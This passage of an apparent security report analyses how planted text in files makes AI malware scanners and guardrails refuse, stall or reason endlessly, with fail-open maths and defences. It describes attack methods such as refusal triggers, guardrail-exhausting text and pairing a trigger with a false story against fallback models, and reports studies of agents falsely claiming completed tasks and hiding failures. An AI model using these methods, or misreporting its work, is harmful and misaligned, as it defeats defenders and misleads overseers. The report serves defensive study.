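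That conclusion is too strong for some of the models. Under the same prompt, the total disruption rate was only 5% for Gemini and 5.4% for GPT-5-Nano when it required three signals. Much of Qwen's disruption was also not due to the attack. The researchers put the attack's net effect on Qwen at 31.5 percentage points under the "unreliable" prompt, which means Qwen failed to advance its task in about two-thirds of trials with no planted phrase. The measure also counts alerts as disruptions even when the prompt told the robot to alert its operator.

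The defences that reduced stops also made the models less responsive to real hazards. When told to distrust all speech, all four models responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards. A real warning and a planted one can use the same words, so the model cannot distinguish them from the transcript alone. The robot stopped more often for reports it could not check visually. Across all conditions, it stopped in 10.9% of trials after a report of an overheating motor, which a camera cannot confirm or rule out, and in 2.4% after a report of a spill on the floor.

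Different phrases worked better than one repeated phrase. Three different phrases stopped Gemini in 98.3% of trials and InternVL in 79.2%, while repeating one phrase three times stopped them in 80.0% and 29.2%. In their written reasoning, the models often treated different warnings as independent evidence of the same emergency. Conversation also increased the effect. Over four turns without a defence, Qwen stopped on 87.0% of the turns that contained a planted phrase.

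The robots' stops resemble refusals but probably have a different cause. Steinberg and Gal tested a version of Qwen from which others had removed the refusal direction, and it stopped in 14.5% of trials, compared with 13.8% for the ordinary version. At least in Qwen, the stops seem to come from a general tendency to act on warnings and commands. Reducing a model's trained refusals may therefore leave it just as easy to halt with a false alarm.

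### Exhausting a guardrail without a refusal

Some agents have a guardrail, a second model that must approve each action before the agent carries it out. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Shield to Target*, found that planted text can make the guardrail reason at great length. Earlier attacks planted difficult puzzles, which a guardrail mostly ignores because its job is to judge safety. Zhou and colleagues instead planted text that imitates a safety assessment with many categories and requirements. The guardrail adopts this structure and works through it, sometimes in an endless loop.

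Zhou and colleagues searched for text that maximised the average length of the guardrail's reasoning, whereas Zhang and colleagues maximised the probability of the answer "unsafe". They developed the text on one open-weight guardrail, TS-Guard-8B, and tested it on that model and seven others, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The models wrote 13 to 63 times as many characters of reasoning as usual, although Zhou and colleagues describe this as an increase in tokens. Six earlier attacks lengthened Claude 3.5 Haiku's reasoning by no more than 20%.

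This attack does harm by delaying the guardrail's check, even if the guardrail eventually approves the action. In a test with ten shopping tasks, the average check took 35 seconds instead of 1.3. A 30-second time limit did not solve the problem. When the system blocked actions whose check had not finished, the agent completed three tasks instead of the usual five. When it allowed them, the agent completed six but submitted a payment that no guardrail had reviewed.

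An operator can recognise this attack by rising delays and costs, whereas an induced refusal may be quick and cost little. The two attacks can also overlap. In a test on a coding agent, the planted text made the guardrail rate some legitimate actions as high-risk, which it had never done before the attack. Such ratings could block the agent's work, as an over-refusal would.

A prompt-injection detector gave the text a score of almost zero. Zhou and colleagues also warn that a more capable guardrail may be more vulnerable because it follows the planted structure more faithfully. Their web test does not clearly support this, since the same text made GPT-4o mini use 39 times as many tokens but DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, only 4.5 times as many.

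### Applying these methods to security analysis

A malware author can plant a computed trigger in a file but does not know what text the pipeline will put before or after it. The closest match among the placements Zhang and colleagues tested is a random point in the request, where success rates were lower but still above 80% for Llama Guard 3. The requests were only about 100 to 3,000 characters long, though, and the attack worked best on the shortest. A thirty-character trigger might have little influence on a classifier when the file is as long as the Hades JavaScript, unless the pipeline splits the file into small pieces and checks each one.

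An attacker's chances depend largely on access to the classifier. An organisation that screens material with an open-weight classifier gives attackers an exact copy on which to optimise triggers. Providers keep the classifiers around their hosted models private, and the poor transfer of triggers to GPT-4o suggests that strings optimised on other models would seldom work against these classifiers. An attacker could search for triggers by sending requests to the provider, but thousands of suspicious requests might get the account restricted.

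TabooRAG-style text would not depend on such access. The attacker has to anticipate the question, which may be easier with security tools because an automated pipeline asks the same few questions about every file. ESET's suggestion that attackers could disguise code as confidential information relies on the same idea as TabooRAG's legal pretexts. But a RAG system presents its documents as sources to trust, while a malware analyst's prompt can warn the model that the file is hostile and may contain false claims. Li and colleagues did not test a system with that warning. Their results apply more directly to assistants that search threat reports or logs, where an attacker's text may be mixed with trustworthy material. Shafran and colleagues list enterprise network logs among the collections an adversary may be able to write to.

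Ignoring possible triggers is less risky in malware analysis than in robotics. A robot that ignores speech may miss a real emergency, but text in a suspicious file is not a legitimate reason to stop examining it. A defender can therefore tell the model not to act on warnings or commands in the file without losing a useful safety signal. The model must still read that text as evidence, and the instruction has no effect on a separate safety classifier.

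## What the security system does after a refusal

An induced refusal stops one model from answering one request. Whether malware then reaches its target depends on how the analysis pipeline responds. The pipeline can release the file, hold it, retry the same model, query a different model, or send the case to a person. It can select one of these responses deliberately only if its software detects the refusal.

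### Noticing a refusal

Refusals by Anthropic's safety classifiers also look like successes in bulk scanning, because Anthropic returns a refused request in a batch as "succeeded". In the example in Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the refused answer contains no text. A scanner that blocks a file only when the answer contains the word "malicious" would release the file after such a refusal, even though nobody decided that a refusal should count as a pass.

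Anthropic tells customers to discard the unfinished text when a classifier interrupts an answer. A program that keeps it could treat an opening paragraph about harmless library code as the whole report.

Trained refusals are harder to recognise because they are ordinary prose. *CT0* (2026), a paper on an AI system built for cybersecurity, tested ways to spot them in 600 of the system's own answers. Half the prompts were aggressive cybersecurity requests, of which the model refused 81%, and half were harmless, of which it refused 13%. A small classifier inside the system identified refusals with 96.5% accuracy in 47 milliseconds. When the language model judged its own answers, it took 321 milliseconds, was 76.7% accurate and missed half of the 282 refusals. Those missed refusals made up nearly all of its errors, which numbered about 140. In a pipeline that releases whatever nobody flags, missed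 refusals are more dangerous than false alarms.

### Five possible next steps

| Next step | What the attacker gains | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Release the file | Entry | No known case with a refusal; shown in tests that stalled a guardrail |
| Hold the file | Disruption of legitimate work | Shown in the same tests |
| Ask the same model again | Delay and extra cost | Partly measured |
| Ask another model | Delay, perhaps a weaker analysis | Observed at Hugging Face, after accidental refusals |
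| Ask a person | Delay, and a claim on reviewers' time | Argued by security companies |

The closest demonstrations of the first two outcomes come from Zhou and colleagues, who planted text that made guardrails reason for too long. In one test with several cooperating agents, the guardrail reached its text limit before giving a verdict, and the system passed malicious content that it would normally have blocked. In the shopping test, where actions went through unreviewed if the guardrail ran out of time, it did so ten times during an 11-step checkout. A refusal would also leave the system without a verdict, so it would have to fall back on a default.

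Holding everything that lacks a verdict keeps malware out but lets an attacker interrupt ordinary business. When Zhou and colleagues made the shopping system block unreviewed actions, it blocked 34 of 55. In another test, where four worker agents shared one guardrail, text planted in one worker's material also made the other three wait 113 to 146 seconds. An attacker may be able to disrupt a company without malware by sending harmless attachments with refusal triggers that hold up its email.

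Asking the same model again helps if refusals are partly random. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of refusal, three attempts would all be refused only 2.7% of the time (0.3³). *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), which tested agents on biosecurity tasks, found that refusals varied between runs, so some retries probably succeed. But Anthropic warns that resending a request to the same model usually produces another refusal. A planted trigger is also still in the file on the second attempt. The CT0 system retried with a version of its model altered to suppress refusals, which only reduced refusals of the hardest prompts from 78% to 60%.

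Retries also use up the customer's rate limit at Anthropic, because refused requests count against it. The company does not charge for a refusal in its "cyber" category that comes before any output, but it does charge for one in its "bio" category, so a comment about biological weapons can make the defender pay for each failed attempt. At OpenAI, a pipeline that keeps resubmitting suspicious files could reach the threshold at which the whole organisation loses access, so one refused file could stop the analysis of all the others.

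Hugging Face took the fourth course when it moved its log analysis to GLM-5.2. Anthropic's automatic switch to another model works only when its classifiers refuse a request, not when the model itself refuses. Later requests in the same conversation can go straight to the replacement for about an hour, so a trigger near the start of an investigation could leave an analyst with a weaker model for much of the work. OpenAI sometimes lets users choose between waiting for extra safety checks and retrying with a faster model that may handle complex requests less well.

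The replacement can also become overloaded, in which case the customer receives the original refusal. Anthropic warns that fallbacks "degrade to refusals under load". An attacker could cause this overload by sending many triggers at once.

A backup model is most useful when it does not refuse the same files as the first model. In JFrog's test, some other companies' models analysed the file that Claude blocked, but both Claude models that Guzmán Lorenzo tested refused the same malware-like code. These small tests suggest choosing a backup from another company, although in the TabooRAG study the same documents caused models from several companies to refuse.

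ESET warns that sending the case to a person gives the attacker time, and Cisco Talos argues that this may allow an intruder to complete the attack. Neither describes an actual incident. The delay doesn't help the attacker if the malware is in an attachment that the pipeline is holding, but malware already running inside the network can keep stealing data during the review.

### Counting missed files

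A simple model shows how much the default matters. Suppose *m* malicious files reach the pipeline. The defending model refuses to analyse a share *q* of them, and detects a share *d* of those it does analyse. If the pipeline fails open, the expected number of missed files is

m[q + (1 − q)(1 − d)]

Here *q* covers the refused files, all of which get through, and (1 − q)(1 − d) covers the files that the model analysed and wrongly cleared. If the pipeline fails closed and sends refused files to a reviewer who catches a share *h* of the malicious ones, the number becomes

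m[q(1 − h) + (1 − q)(1 − d)]

The following figures are illustrative, not measured. Out of 10,000 files, 20 are malicious. The model refuses 30% of the malicious files and detects 95% of those it analyses, and the reviewer never makes a mistake (h = 1). Then

failing open: 20[0.30 + 0.70 × 0.05] = 6.7 missed files

failing closed: 20[0.30 × 0 + 0.70 × 0.05] = 0.7 missed files

If the model never refused, it would miss one file (20 × 0.05). With refusals, the fail-open pipeline misses almost seven times as many, while the fail-closed pipeline misses slightly fewer because the reviewer catches some files that the model would have cleared.

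This improvement depends on the reviewer. Compared with a model that never refuses, a fail-closed pipeline misses an additional mq(d − h) files. The number is positive only if the reviewer is worse at detection than the model. With a reviewer who catches 80%, the same pipeline misses 1.9 files. The table shows how the results change if an attacker finds a trigger that works on most malicious files:

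| Share of malicious files refused | Missed, failing open | Missed, failing closed, perfect reviewer | Missed, failing closed, reviewer catches 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 30% | 6.7 | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| 90% | 18.1 | 0.1 | 3.7 |

If the pipeline fails closed and a careful reviewer checks what the model refused, a trigger that causes refusals more reliably hurts the attacker, because more of the malware reaches someone who will recognise it.

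The formulas count only missed files, not the harm done while a file waits for review or the disruption caused by holding harmless ones. If the model also refuses 1% of the 9,980 harmless files, the reviewer receives about 100 of them in addition to the six malicious ones. Reviewing all 106 at 15 minutes each would take about 26 hours.

### A refusal as evidence

In the same example, 6 of the 106 refused files (5.7%) are malicious, compared with 0.2% of all files, so a refused file is about 28 times as likely to be malicious as a file picked at random. A refusal is therefore a good reason to examine a file sooner, though not to delete it, because most refused files are still harmless. A pipeline that discards refusals as failed jobs loses this information.

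How much a refusal reveals depends on how often the model refuses harmless files. Let *n* be the number of harmless files and *b* the share of them that the model refuses. The probability that a refused file is malicious is

mq / (mq + nb)

In terms of odds, a refusal multiplies the odds that a file is malicious by q/b, which is 30 in the example. As *b* rises towards *q*, the refusal becomes worthless as evidence:

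| Share of harmless files refused | Harmless files refused | Refused files that are malicious |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 37.5% |
| 1% | 100 | 5.7% |
| 5% | 499 | 1.2% |
| 30% | 2,994 | 0.2% |

The CT0 system refused aggressive prompts only about six times as often as harmless ones. If a file scanner refused malicious and harmless files at the same rates, about 1.2% of the files it refused would be malicious, and the reviewer would have more than 1,300 files to examine. This is a rough guide because prompts are not files, but it suggests the example's factor of 30 may be optimistic.

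An attacker can make refusals a weaker sign of malicious files by adding triggers to harmless ones. Suppose someone uploads 1,000 harmless packages to a public index, each with a trigger that works 30% of the time. The model refuses another 300 files. The malicious share of refusals falls from 5.7% to 1.5%, and review time rises from about 26 hours to more than 100. A team that can review 150 files a day could handle the original 106 refusals but would fall behind by about 256 files a day after the attack. It might then release refused files without reading them, so the pipeline would fail open even though its settings had not changed. Nobody has reported such an attack, but it would require little more than the ability to publish packages.

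The planted text is usually better evidence of malware than the refusal, which ordinary security code can also trigger. JFrog advises defenders to treat any attempt to manipulate the analyser as suspicious, whatever the model's verdict. Such an attempt does not prove that the code is malware, however. The fingerprinting script that veritas found, for example, may not have been.

The category of a refusal may also help. According to Anthropic, harmless security work can set off the "cyber" category, while "bio" was among the categories with few false positives as of September 2026. A "bio" refusal during a scan of an accounting program would therefore be more suspicious than a "cyber" one. This clue would have been weaker for the Hades packages because several were altered versions of real biology software, and legitimate life-science work can also set off the "bio" category.

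### Adding a detector that does not use AI

A refusal trigger has no direct effect on software that does not interpret language. An analysis quoted by Schneier lists methods that still work on a file like the one in the Hades packages, including YARA rules (which search for known patterns), entropy checks (which measure how random the data look) and rules about a program's behaviour. JFrog's sample had several features that such methods can detect. It ran a script on installation although the package supposedly held only type definitions, it executed a large scrambled string, and it depended on Bun, a JavaScript tool that such a package should not need.

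Suppose a detector of this kind examines every file, catches a share *s* of the malicious ones, and can block a file by itself. If it fails independently of the model, it multiplies the number of missed files by (1 − s). For a fail-open pipeline, the total becomes

m(1 − s)[q + (1 − q)(1 − d)]

With s = 0.80, the illustrative fail-open pipeline misses 1.3 files instead of 6.7, and the fail-closed one misses 0.14 instead of 0.7.

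The detector can also help prioritize the refused files for review. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless files, it will flag about 4.8 of the six refused malicious files and one of the 100 refused harmless ones. A reviewer who starts with the six or so flagged files will quickly find most of the refused malware. In practice the list would probably be longer, because legitimate hacking tools may trigger both the model's safeguards and the detector's rules. If the detector flagged 20% of the refused harmless files, only about a fifth of the list would be malicious.

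The assumption that detectors fail independently is a strong one, because one change to a file can weaken several of them at once. Panther's *Nothing to Declare* describes a scanner that combines a language model with YARA and GuardDog, a tool that looks for suspicious patterns in packages. Between November 2025 and January 2026, the scanner detected 565 malicious packages on npm, the main public index of JavaScript packages. But when an attacker compiled the malicious code and scrambled its text, the YARA rules had no strings to match, GuardDog had only a harmless JavaScript front to scan, and the whole scanner became less effective.

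In the example, a detector could still catch 80% of all malicious files while catching only half of those that the model refuses or wrongly clears. The fail-open pipeline would then miss about 3.4 files, two and a half times the number calculated by assuming independence. An attacker who both scrambles the code and plants a trigger is trying to make the model and the detector fail on the same file.

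The design of the pipeline can create the same problem. If a detector passes its findings only to the model, and the model alone decides, a refusal discards the detector's warnings along with the model's verdict. Following ESET's advice that no single model should have sole authority to declare code safe would avoid this.

### Agents that stop partway

A refusal can do more harm to an agent that responds to intrusions by itself than to a file scanner. Campbell and colleagues argue that, because nobody is there to reword a refused question, an agent "either receives assistance or fails silently", perhaps leaving a system exposed while reporting the task complete. They did not test agents, so this is a prediction. It is also too sweeping, since developers can program an agent to recognise refusals and retry with another model. The risk is greatest for agents whose developers did not plan for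 refusals.

False reports of success are well documented, though not as a consequence of refusals. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 runs of customer-service agents, of which 1,730 failed. In nearly half of the failed airline and retail runs, the agent claimed to have done something it had not, such as issuing a refund. The share was 3% in failed telecom runs, where a simulated customer could check the result. The difference suggests that independent checks help, although the tasks also differed in other ways.

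These figures may not apply to refusals. Advani classified a plain statement of inability as an honest failure, so an agent that relayed a refusal would not have counted as making a false report. In a second set of tasks, Advani excluded 3,120 runs in which the agent stopped without reporting any status, and a run cut off by a classifier might look the same.

A refusal could still lead to a false report if one agent depends on another. An agent that uses a separate model to analyse malware may treat that model's refusal as a broken tool. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tested 11 models on 200 tasks with obstacles such as broken tools, and found agents that concealed their failure and took steps nobody had requested. *Agents of Chaos*, a February 2026 study of deployed agents, also found several that reported completing tasks when the system's state showed otherwise. No experiment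 has yet tested whether a refusal during defensive work produces the same behaviour.

Having another model read the agent's account is a weak safeguard. In Advani's customer-service tests, no combination of judge model and instructions scored above 0.65 at separating false successes from real ones, where 0.5 is guessing, because the judges tended to accept confident closing statements. For a security agent, checking whether the stolen password still works would be better evidence.

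The third danger is that an agent stops midway through containment. Suppose it disconnects an infected computer, but the model then refuses to analyse the malware, and the agent stops before cancelling the credentials that the malware stole. The intruder now knows that someone has noticed and can still log in elsewhere, which may be worse than if containment had started late. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a benchmark of offensive and defensive security agents, similarly ends a run at the first refusal that the agent's software detects, and the researchers score whatever the agent has produced by then.

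When Anthropic's service switches models partway through a streamed answer, the replacement model receives the text written so far but not the first model's requests to use tools. If the defender's software has already acted on one of those requests, the replacement might repeat the action or plan as though it had never happened.

This danger is so far theoretical. When hosted models blocked an analysis at Hugging Face, the staff directing it could see the problem and change models. An agent working alone may have only its default behaviour to fall back on. OpenAI advises developers to make agents that can take sensitive security actions fail closed when review is unavailable, which limits the damage a mistaken agent can do. A file scanner that fails closed keeps the attacker out, but an agent that fails closed in the middle of containment takes no further action, so the intruder stays connected.

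## Handling hostile files and failed analyses

An operator who cannot retrain a hosted model can still control what the model reads and what happens when it refuses. Many of the available measures are cheap, but researchers have mostly tested them against false verdicts, so it is less certain how well they prevent refusals.

### Preparing the file

The simplest measure is to mark the file's contents as untrusted. The pipeline puts them between delimiters, and the operator's instructions warn the model that everything inside may come from an attacker. In Fetterman's view, a model should always treat text in a sample as evidence and never as an instruction.

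Choi and colleagues tried this on Gemini 2.5 Pro with the malware they had disguised as a security product. In their prompt, they described all strings and metadata as attacker-controlled and told the model to verify any claims in the file about itself. Gemini then called 15 of the 35 malicious files benign, down from 29. That is a large improvement for a few lines of prompt, but Gemini still missed more than 40% of the malware.

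Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026), in a different paper also titled *ALIBI*, got worse results from such instructions. They had an AI agent write C and C++ functions containing a real bug, then add comments claiming that the bug could never occur. The agent read the detector's explanation after each attempt and revised its comments for up to five rounds. The table shows how often the comments made four AI bug detectors miss a bug they had previously found:

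| Defence | OpenVul | VulnLLM-R | Vul-RAG | VulTrial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 91.2% | 95.5% | 100.0% |
| Instruction to distrust comments | 93.9% | 93.8% | 42.3% | 99.0% |
| Instruction to analyse the code first | 91.3% | 92.9% | 48.6% | 100.0% |
| Separate first analysis without comments | 49.6% | 0.0% | 49.5% | 96.2% |
| Filter that removes unverifiable comments | 2.5% | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.6% |

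The instructions made a large difference only to Vul-RAG. OpenVul and VulTrial later repeated the comments' claims as established facts. The last row is not fully comparable with the others because it shows how often the attack's strongest existing comments evaded the filter, and the agent could not revise them against it.

This attacker was unusually well informed, because a malware author can rarely read the explanations a target's private scanner produces. Wu and Nita-Rotaru also tried one fixed comment instead, which fooled the undefended detectors in only 2.6% to 17.3% of cases.

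Marking a file's contents as data could keep a model from mistaking a planted request for the user's own, but a safety classifier that scans the whole input still receives the forbidden text.

If comments are stripped from a file before submission, neither the model nor the classifier receives them. This would have removed the triggers in both the Hades and GuardBreaker scripts, but it leaves misleading names and decoy code in place. Rao and colleagues, for example, put a destructive command inside a block of code that can never run, and deleting the comment beside it leaves the command. In Guzmán Lorenzo's tests, Opus 4.6 ignored planted comments but appeared to refuse readable functions that resembled malware, so stripping comments would have left the apparent cause of the refusals in place.

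Code can also mislead a model without any comments. In *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026), Tian, Yu and colleagues altered 40 real applications to hide their vulnerabilities from attackers' AI agents. One alteration removed dangerous characters from an input and later restored them, so the input appeared to have been cleaned. Claude Code found every vulnerability in the original programs but only 45% after the changes. The agents missed flaws rather than refusing, but a malware author could use similar code against a scanner that strips comments.

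Stripping comments also discards evidence. A comment addressed to AI models is a reason for suspicion, and Talos used one such comment to connect scripts by several different actors. Wu and Nita-Rotaru reject removing all comments because comments help models find vulnerabilities. This objection is weaker for malware, whose author has little reason to write honest comments.

A better arrangement separates the comments from the code but keeps them. The model analyses the code alone, while ordinary software searches the comments and adds any finding to the case. Later stages must also take the code-only analysis into account. VulTrial gained almost nothing from this arrangement because its agents debate each finding, and the later agents used the comments to dismiss the first analysis. An operator can prevent this with a rule that comments may make a file more suspicious but never less.

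Separating comments requires a parser for each language, and attackers can write files that it parses incorrectly. If the parser treats working malicious code as a comment, that code never reaches the model. ESET warns that unusual or awkwardly structured files may be cut short or only partly parsed.

Splitting a file limits a trigger to the piece that contains it, provided the pipeline keeps the results from the other pieces. The pipeline should split by size or program structure, because the Hades file had all its working code on one line. Splitting can hide behaviour that looks malicious only as a whole, such as reading passwords in one function and uploading them in another. It also increases accidental refusals. If a model refuses each harmless piece with probability *b*, independently of the others, the chance that it refuses at least one of *k* pieces is

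1 − (1 − b)^k

With b = 0.01 and k = 50, a pipeline that escalates a file whenever the model refuses any piece would escalate about 39% of harmless files.

For compiled programs, a pipeline usually sends the model extracted features instead of the whole file, but these can still include the attacker's text. Choi and colleagues' software extracted imported functions, file metadata and all readable strings, so their false story reached the model intact. A pipeline could withhold the strings and send only facts that ordinary software derives from them, such as the number of web addresses. The model would then lose some of its best clues, because strings can reveal commands and the servers that malware contacts.

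Choi and colleagues recommend separating the claims in a file from verified facts. If a program contains a claim that it comes from a known company, the pipeline would check its digital signature and tell the model whether the claim is verified, unverified or contradicted. This would help against impersonation but not against text about weapons, which contains no claim to check.

### Searching for the trigger

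Besides signature rules such as YARA, a pipeline can use behavioural analysis, which runs the file in a sandbox (an isolated test environment), where comments in the file have no effect. Each run takes time, and malware may stay inactive if it detects the sandbox.

Changes aimed at a model can also weaken conventional detection. After Choi and colleagues added their false story, Windows Defender missed 10 of the 39 files it had previously detected. This happened because the added data changed file features that Defender's rules depend on, not because Defender interpreted the story.

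Defenders can also search for the trigger. *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) describes a Talos toolkit that searches strings extracted from files, records of sandbox behaviour and antivirus labels. One of its filters looks for text addressed to AI analysis systems. The toolkit then applies YARA rules to the candidates, first to identify traces of AI and then to find combinations that suggest how the malware uses or targets AI.

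Such text has to be readable only when the model processes it, so it may stay encoded until another tool, or the model itself, decodes it. Fetterman's claim that the text must be plain, and so is always detectable, is therefore too strong as a general rule, though it is true of the comments in Hades and GuardBreaker.

In his main experiment, Guzmán Lorenzo gave variables misleading names, then scrambled the programs and encoded their strings. Opus 4.6 put the wrong names into its reconstructed code in all 13 baseline runs, and warning it that the names might be adversarial made no difference in three further runs. An automatic unscrambling tool, webcrack, could not fully decode one of his more heavily protected files. A word search of such a file might miss names that the model would later recover. The names were not meant to cause refusals, but an attacker could hide a refusal trigger in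 the same way.

An attacker could also split a phrase that triggers refusals into fragments that the program joins when it runs. A search for the whole phrase would miss it, but a model that works out what the code does might reconstruct it. Splitting the phrase makes the attack less reliable, because a safety classifier may not recognise the fragments either. However, a classifier that inspects the model's answer may react once the model has written out the phrase. Defenders therefore need to search the original file, each decoded version of it, and the output of each tool.

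A classifier trained on meaning could catch new wordings that a fixed rule would miss. Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, built one that examines each sentence in the light of the user's question and the surrounding text. It represents the sentence *s* in a document *D*, given a question *q*, by two lists of numbers:

φ(s) and φ(q, D) − φ(q, D without s)

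Here φ is an embedding. The first list represents what the sentence means, and the second how much the sentence changes the meaning of the whole. A request about weapons in an accounting script should therefore stand out.

Liu and colleagues also trained the classifier on paraphrased attacks, since rewording defeats many earlier filters. It outperformed those filters in tests on AI agents that handle tasks such as banking and travel, but the researchers did not test it on malware. It is designed to delete malicious instructions, and deleting too much harms the agent's work. A malware scanner can flag a sentence without deleting it, so false alarms would do less harm.

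Most organisations would probably find few triggers at present. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) examined 405 samples that involved AI, from malware that imitates AI brands to malware that runs AI agents. Only 12 had appeared on computers protected by the company's endpoint product, and most of the 405 were experimental code or researchers' submissions. Many matches in a trigger search may therefore come from security research that quotes known triggers. The search is still worthwhile because it takes little effort and can explain a refusal that would otherwise look accidental.

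### Sending refused work to another model

Cisco Talos describes a hybrid design in which an organisation uses a hosted model for most work. Gateway software between the pipeline and the models checks each response. When it recognises a refusal, it sends the same request to a smaller, less restricted model that the organisation controls.

Talos is too optimistic in listing "a guaranteed response" among the benefits. The gateway may not detect a trained refusal written as ordinary prose, and open-weight models also refuse, as several did in the Acoda and TabooRAG studies. An operator has to test a particular fallback before relying on it.

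The second analysis starts only after the first has failed, which may be late in a long answer if a classifier interrupts the first model. For urgent cases, an operator could send the file to both models at once and pay for two analyses. A second hosted provider is quicker to set up than a local model, but it may react to the same trigger and receives another copy of the evidence. DeGrazia points out in *When Frontier Models Say No* that a local model kept Hugging Face's stolen credentials from reaching a third party.

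Running a model locally requires suitable hardware and people who can maintain it. Talos warns that graphics processors can take months to obtain. An organisation can instead rent capacity from a service that runs the customer's chosen model without adding its own safeguards. But dedicated capacity is often scarce, and shared capacity may bring back the same restrictions. Talos also suggests that companies in one industry could pay for a shared model, but they would all need it at once if the whole industry were attacked.

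*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) notes that running an open-weight model replaces a provider's fees with the costs of computing, engineering, maintenance and checking results. A cheap model that raises many false alarms can cost more overall because people have to investigate them.

Two models may also interpret the same file differently, which Talos identifies as the main drawback of the hybrid design. For example, the false story that got a "benign" verdict from Gemini 2.5 Pro never got one from GPT-5.5 Pro or Claude Opus 4.7. An operator can measure the difference in advance by comparing the two models' verdicts on files that neither refuses.

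Attackers could exploit the same difference with a file that carries a refusal trigger for the first model and a false story for the second. The refusal would send the file to the fallback model, which is easier to deceive, and the story would only have to work there. No public report describes this combination, but attackers already use both components separately. The gateway should therefore pass on the fact that the first model refused, and a "clean" verdict from the fallback alone should not be enough to release the file.

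A model with fewer restrictions is not necessarily easier to mislead, since refusing harmful requests and accepting false claims are different behaviours. But small models are often worse at analysis and easier to manipulate. Two of Wu and Nita-Rotaru's detectors were specialised models with about 4 and 7 billion parameters, and the comments misled each of them more than 90% of the time when no defence was used.

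### Open-weight models on security tasks

The best open-weight models now match leading closed models on at least one kind of defensive work. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (Garg, Gottumukkala and colleagues, 2026) compared 26 models on 50 tasks in which an agent reads a report about an attack, searches logs for evidence of it and writes a rule to detect it.

| Model | Weights | Score | Cost of 50 tasks |
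|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-flash | Open | 0.74 | $2 |
| Kimi-K3 | Open | 0.72 | $32 |
| Grok-4.6 | Closed | 0.71 | $28 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 0.69 | $50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 0.68 | At least $9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Open | 0.68 | $10 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 0.66 | $13 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Open | 0.52 | $0.70 |

The differences near the top are small. In another run, GLM-5.3-flash scored 0.70, which would have put it third. The comparison also left out Anthropic's Fable. The costs are list prices for hosted services and may differ from what an organisation would pay to run the models itself.

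These scores come from runs in which the models could send up to 300 messages per task. Under the benchmark's usual limit of 70, DeepSeek-v4-flash failed to finish 12 of the 50 tasks, and each unfinished task scored zero. Its score rose from 0.51 to 0.62 when Garg and colleagues raised the limit. An operator who sets the same limit for both models may therefore underestimate the fallback, although allowing more messages could delay an urgent investigation.

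Open-weight models did less well in two other comparisons. *HIDBench* (2026) tested how well models find intrusions in records of a computer's activity. On one dataset, about 90% of the alarms raised by closed models were correct, compared with 82% for open ones, and the gap grew on harder datasets. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 80.5% on malware analysis of medium difficulty, while DeepSeek-Reasoner and o3-mini, a closed model, scored below 50%. The newer open-weight models in Garg and colleagues' comparison may have narrowed these gaps. Tian and colleagues cite an 84.5% success rate for GLM-5.3, running in Claude Code, at reproducing known software vulnerabilities.

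None of these benchmarks measures how a model performs after another model has refused, or how easily hostile text misleads it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that estimating how much GLM-5.2 contributed at Hugging Face would require matched trials of incident response. An operator therefore has to test models on its own files.

### Testing and rehearsal

The Cisco Talos comparison of models and effort settings offers a practical method for such tests. Each model examined about 80,000 log records in four analyst roles and judged whether they were real or synthetic. Talos repeated the whole set five times. It counted failed attempts and retries towards the cost and time of each usable set of answers, so refusing could not make a model look cheap.

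Claude Sonnet 5 had no refusals or blocks at low or medium effort, one at high effort, four at the next setting and five at the maximum. Lowering the effort may therefore be the cheapest way to avoid some refusals, though it can weaken the analysis. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73 out of 100 at low effort and 96.25 at its highest setting, but the run at the highest setting took 34 minutes instead of six and cost ten times as much.

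Talos left Fable out of the main comparison because safeguards blocked 21 of 31 attempts in early tests. Even after retries, 10 of the 20 planned reviews never produced an answer. This happened even though Talos used an account with verified access, so a provider's approval does not remove the need for testing.

In its own tests, an organisation should run any sample that contains a known trigger both with the trigger and with it removed. If a model refuses none of 100 independent cases, its true refusal rate could still be about 3%, because a model with that rate would have about a 5% chance of refusing none (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Ruling out a rate above 1% with 95% confidence takes about 300 cases. Operators need to repeat the test when a provider changes a model or its safeguards.

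Staff also need to rehearse using the fallback. DeGrazia relays Hugging Face's advice to have a capable local model checked and ready before an incident. In an exercise, staff could lose access to the main provider without warning and have to investigate an old case with the fallback. The most useful thing to measure is how long they take to reach an answer they can act on. The exercise may also reveal ordinary problems, such as missing passwords or prompts that work with only one model.

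Finally, an organisation has to decide who may relax restrictions during an incident. Cisco Talos argues that safeguards belong in the organisation's own software around the model, where authorised staff can temporarily remove specific ones. This software cannot lift a provider's restrictions, but it can control when staff may use a less restricted model and what that model may do. For example, it could let the model discuss an exploit but not run commands or change accounts. Such limits matter because the model reads hostile text, and ESET warns that attackers could hijack an agent's calls to outside tools. A named person could approve each exception for a fixed period, with a deputy available at night, so that staff do not lose time looking for someone with authority.

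## Changing what the model refuses and for whom

An operator can prepare for refusals, but only the provider can retrain a hosted model or adjust the classifiers around it. The provider usually cannot tell whether a request about malware comes from a defender or a criminal. It can choose how much risk to accept, train the model to limit what its answers reveal, or find out more about who is asking.

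### The cost of a refusal

Suppose that a request has a probability *p* of coming from someone who would misuse the answer. Helping a misuser costs C_m, and refusing a legitimate user costs C_r. Answering then has an expected cost of pC_m, and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − p)C_r. Refusing is better when

p > C_r / (C_m + C_r)

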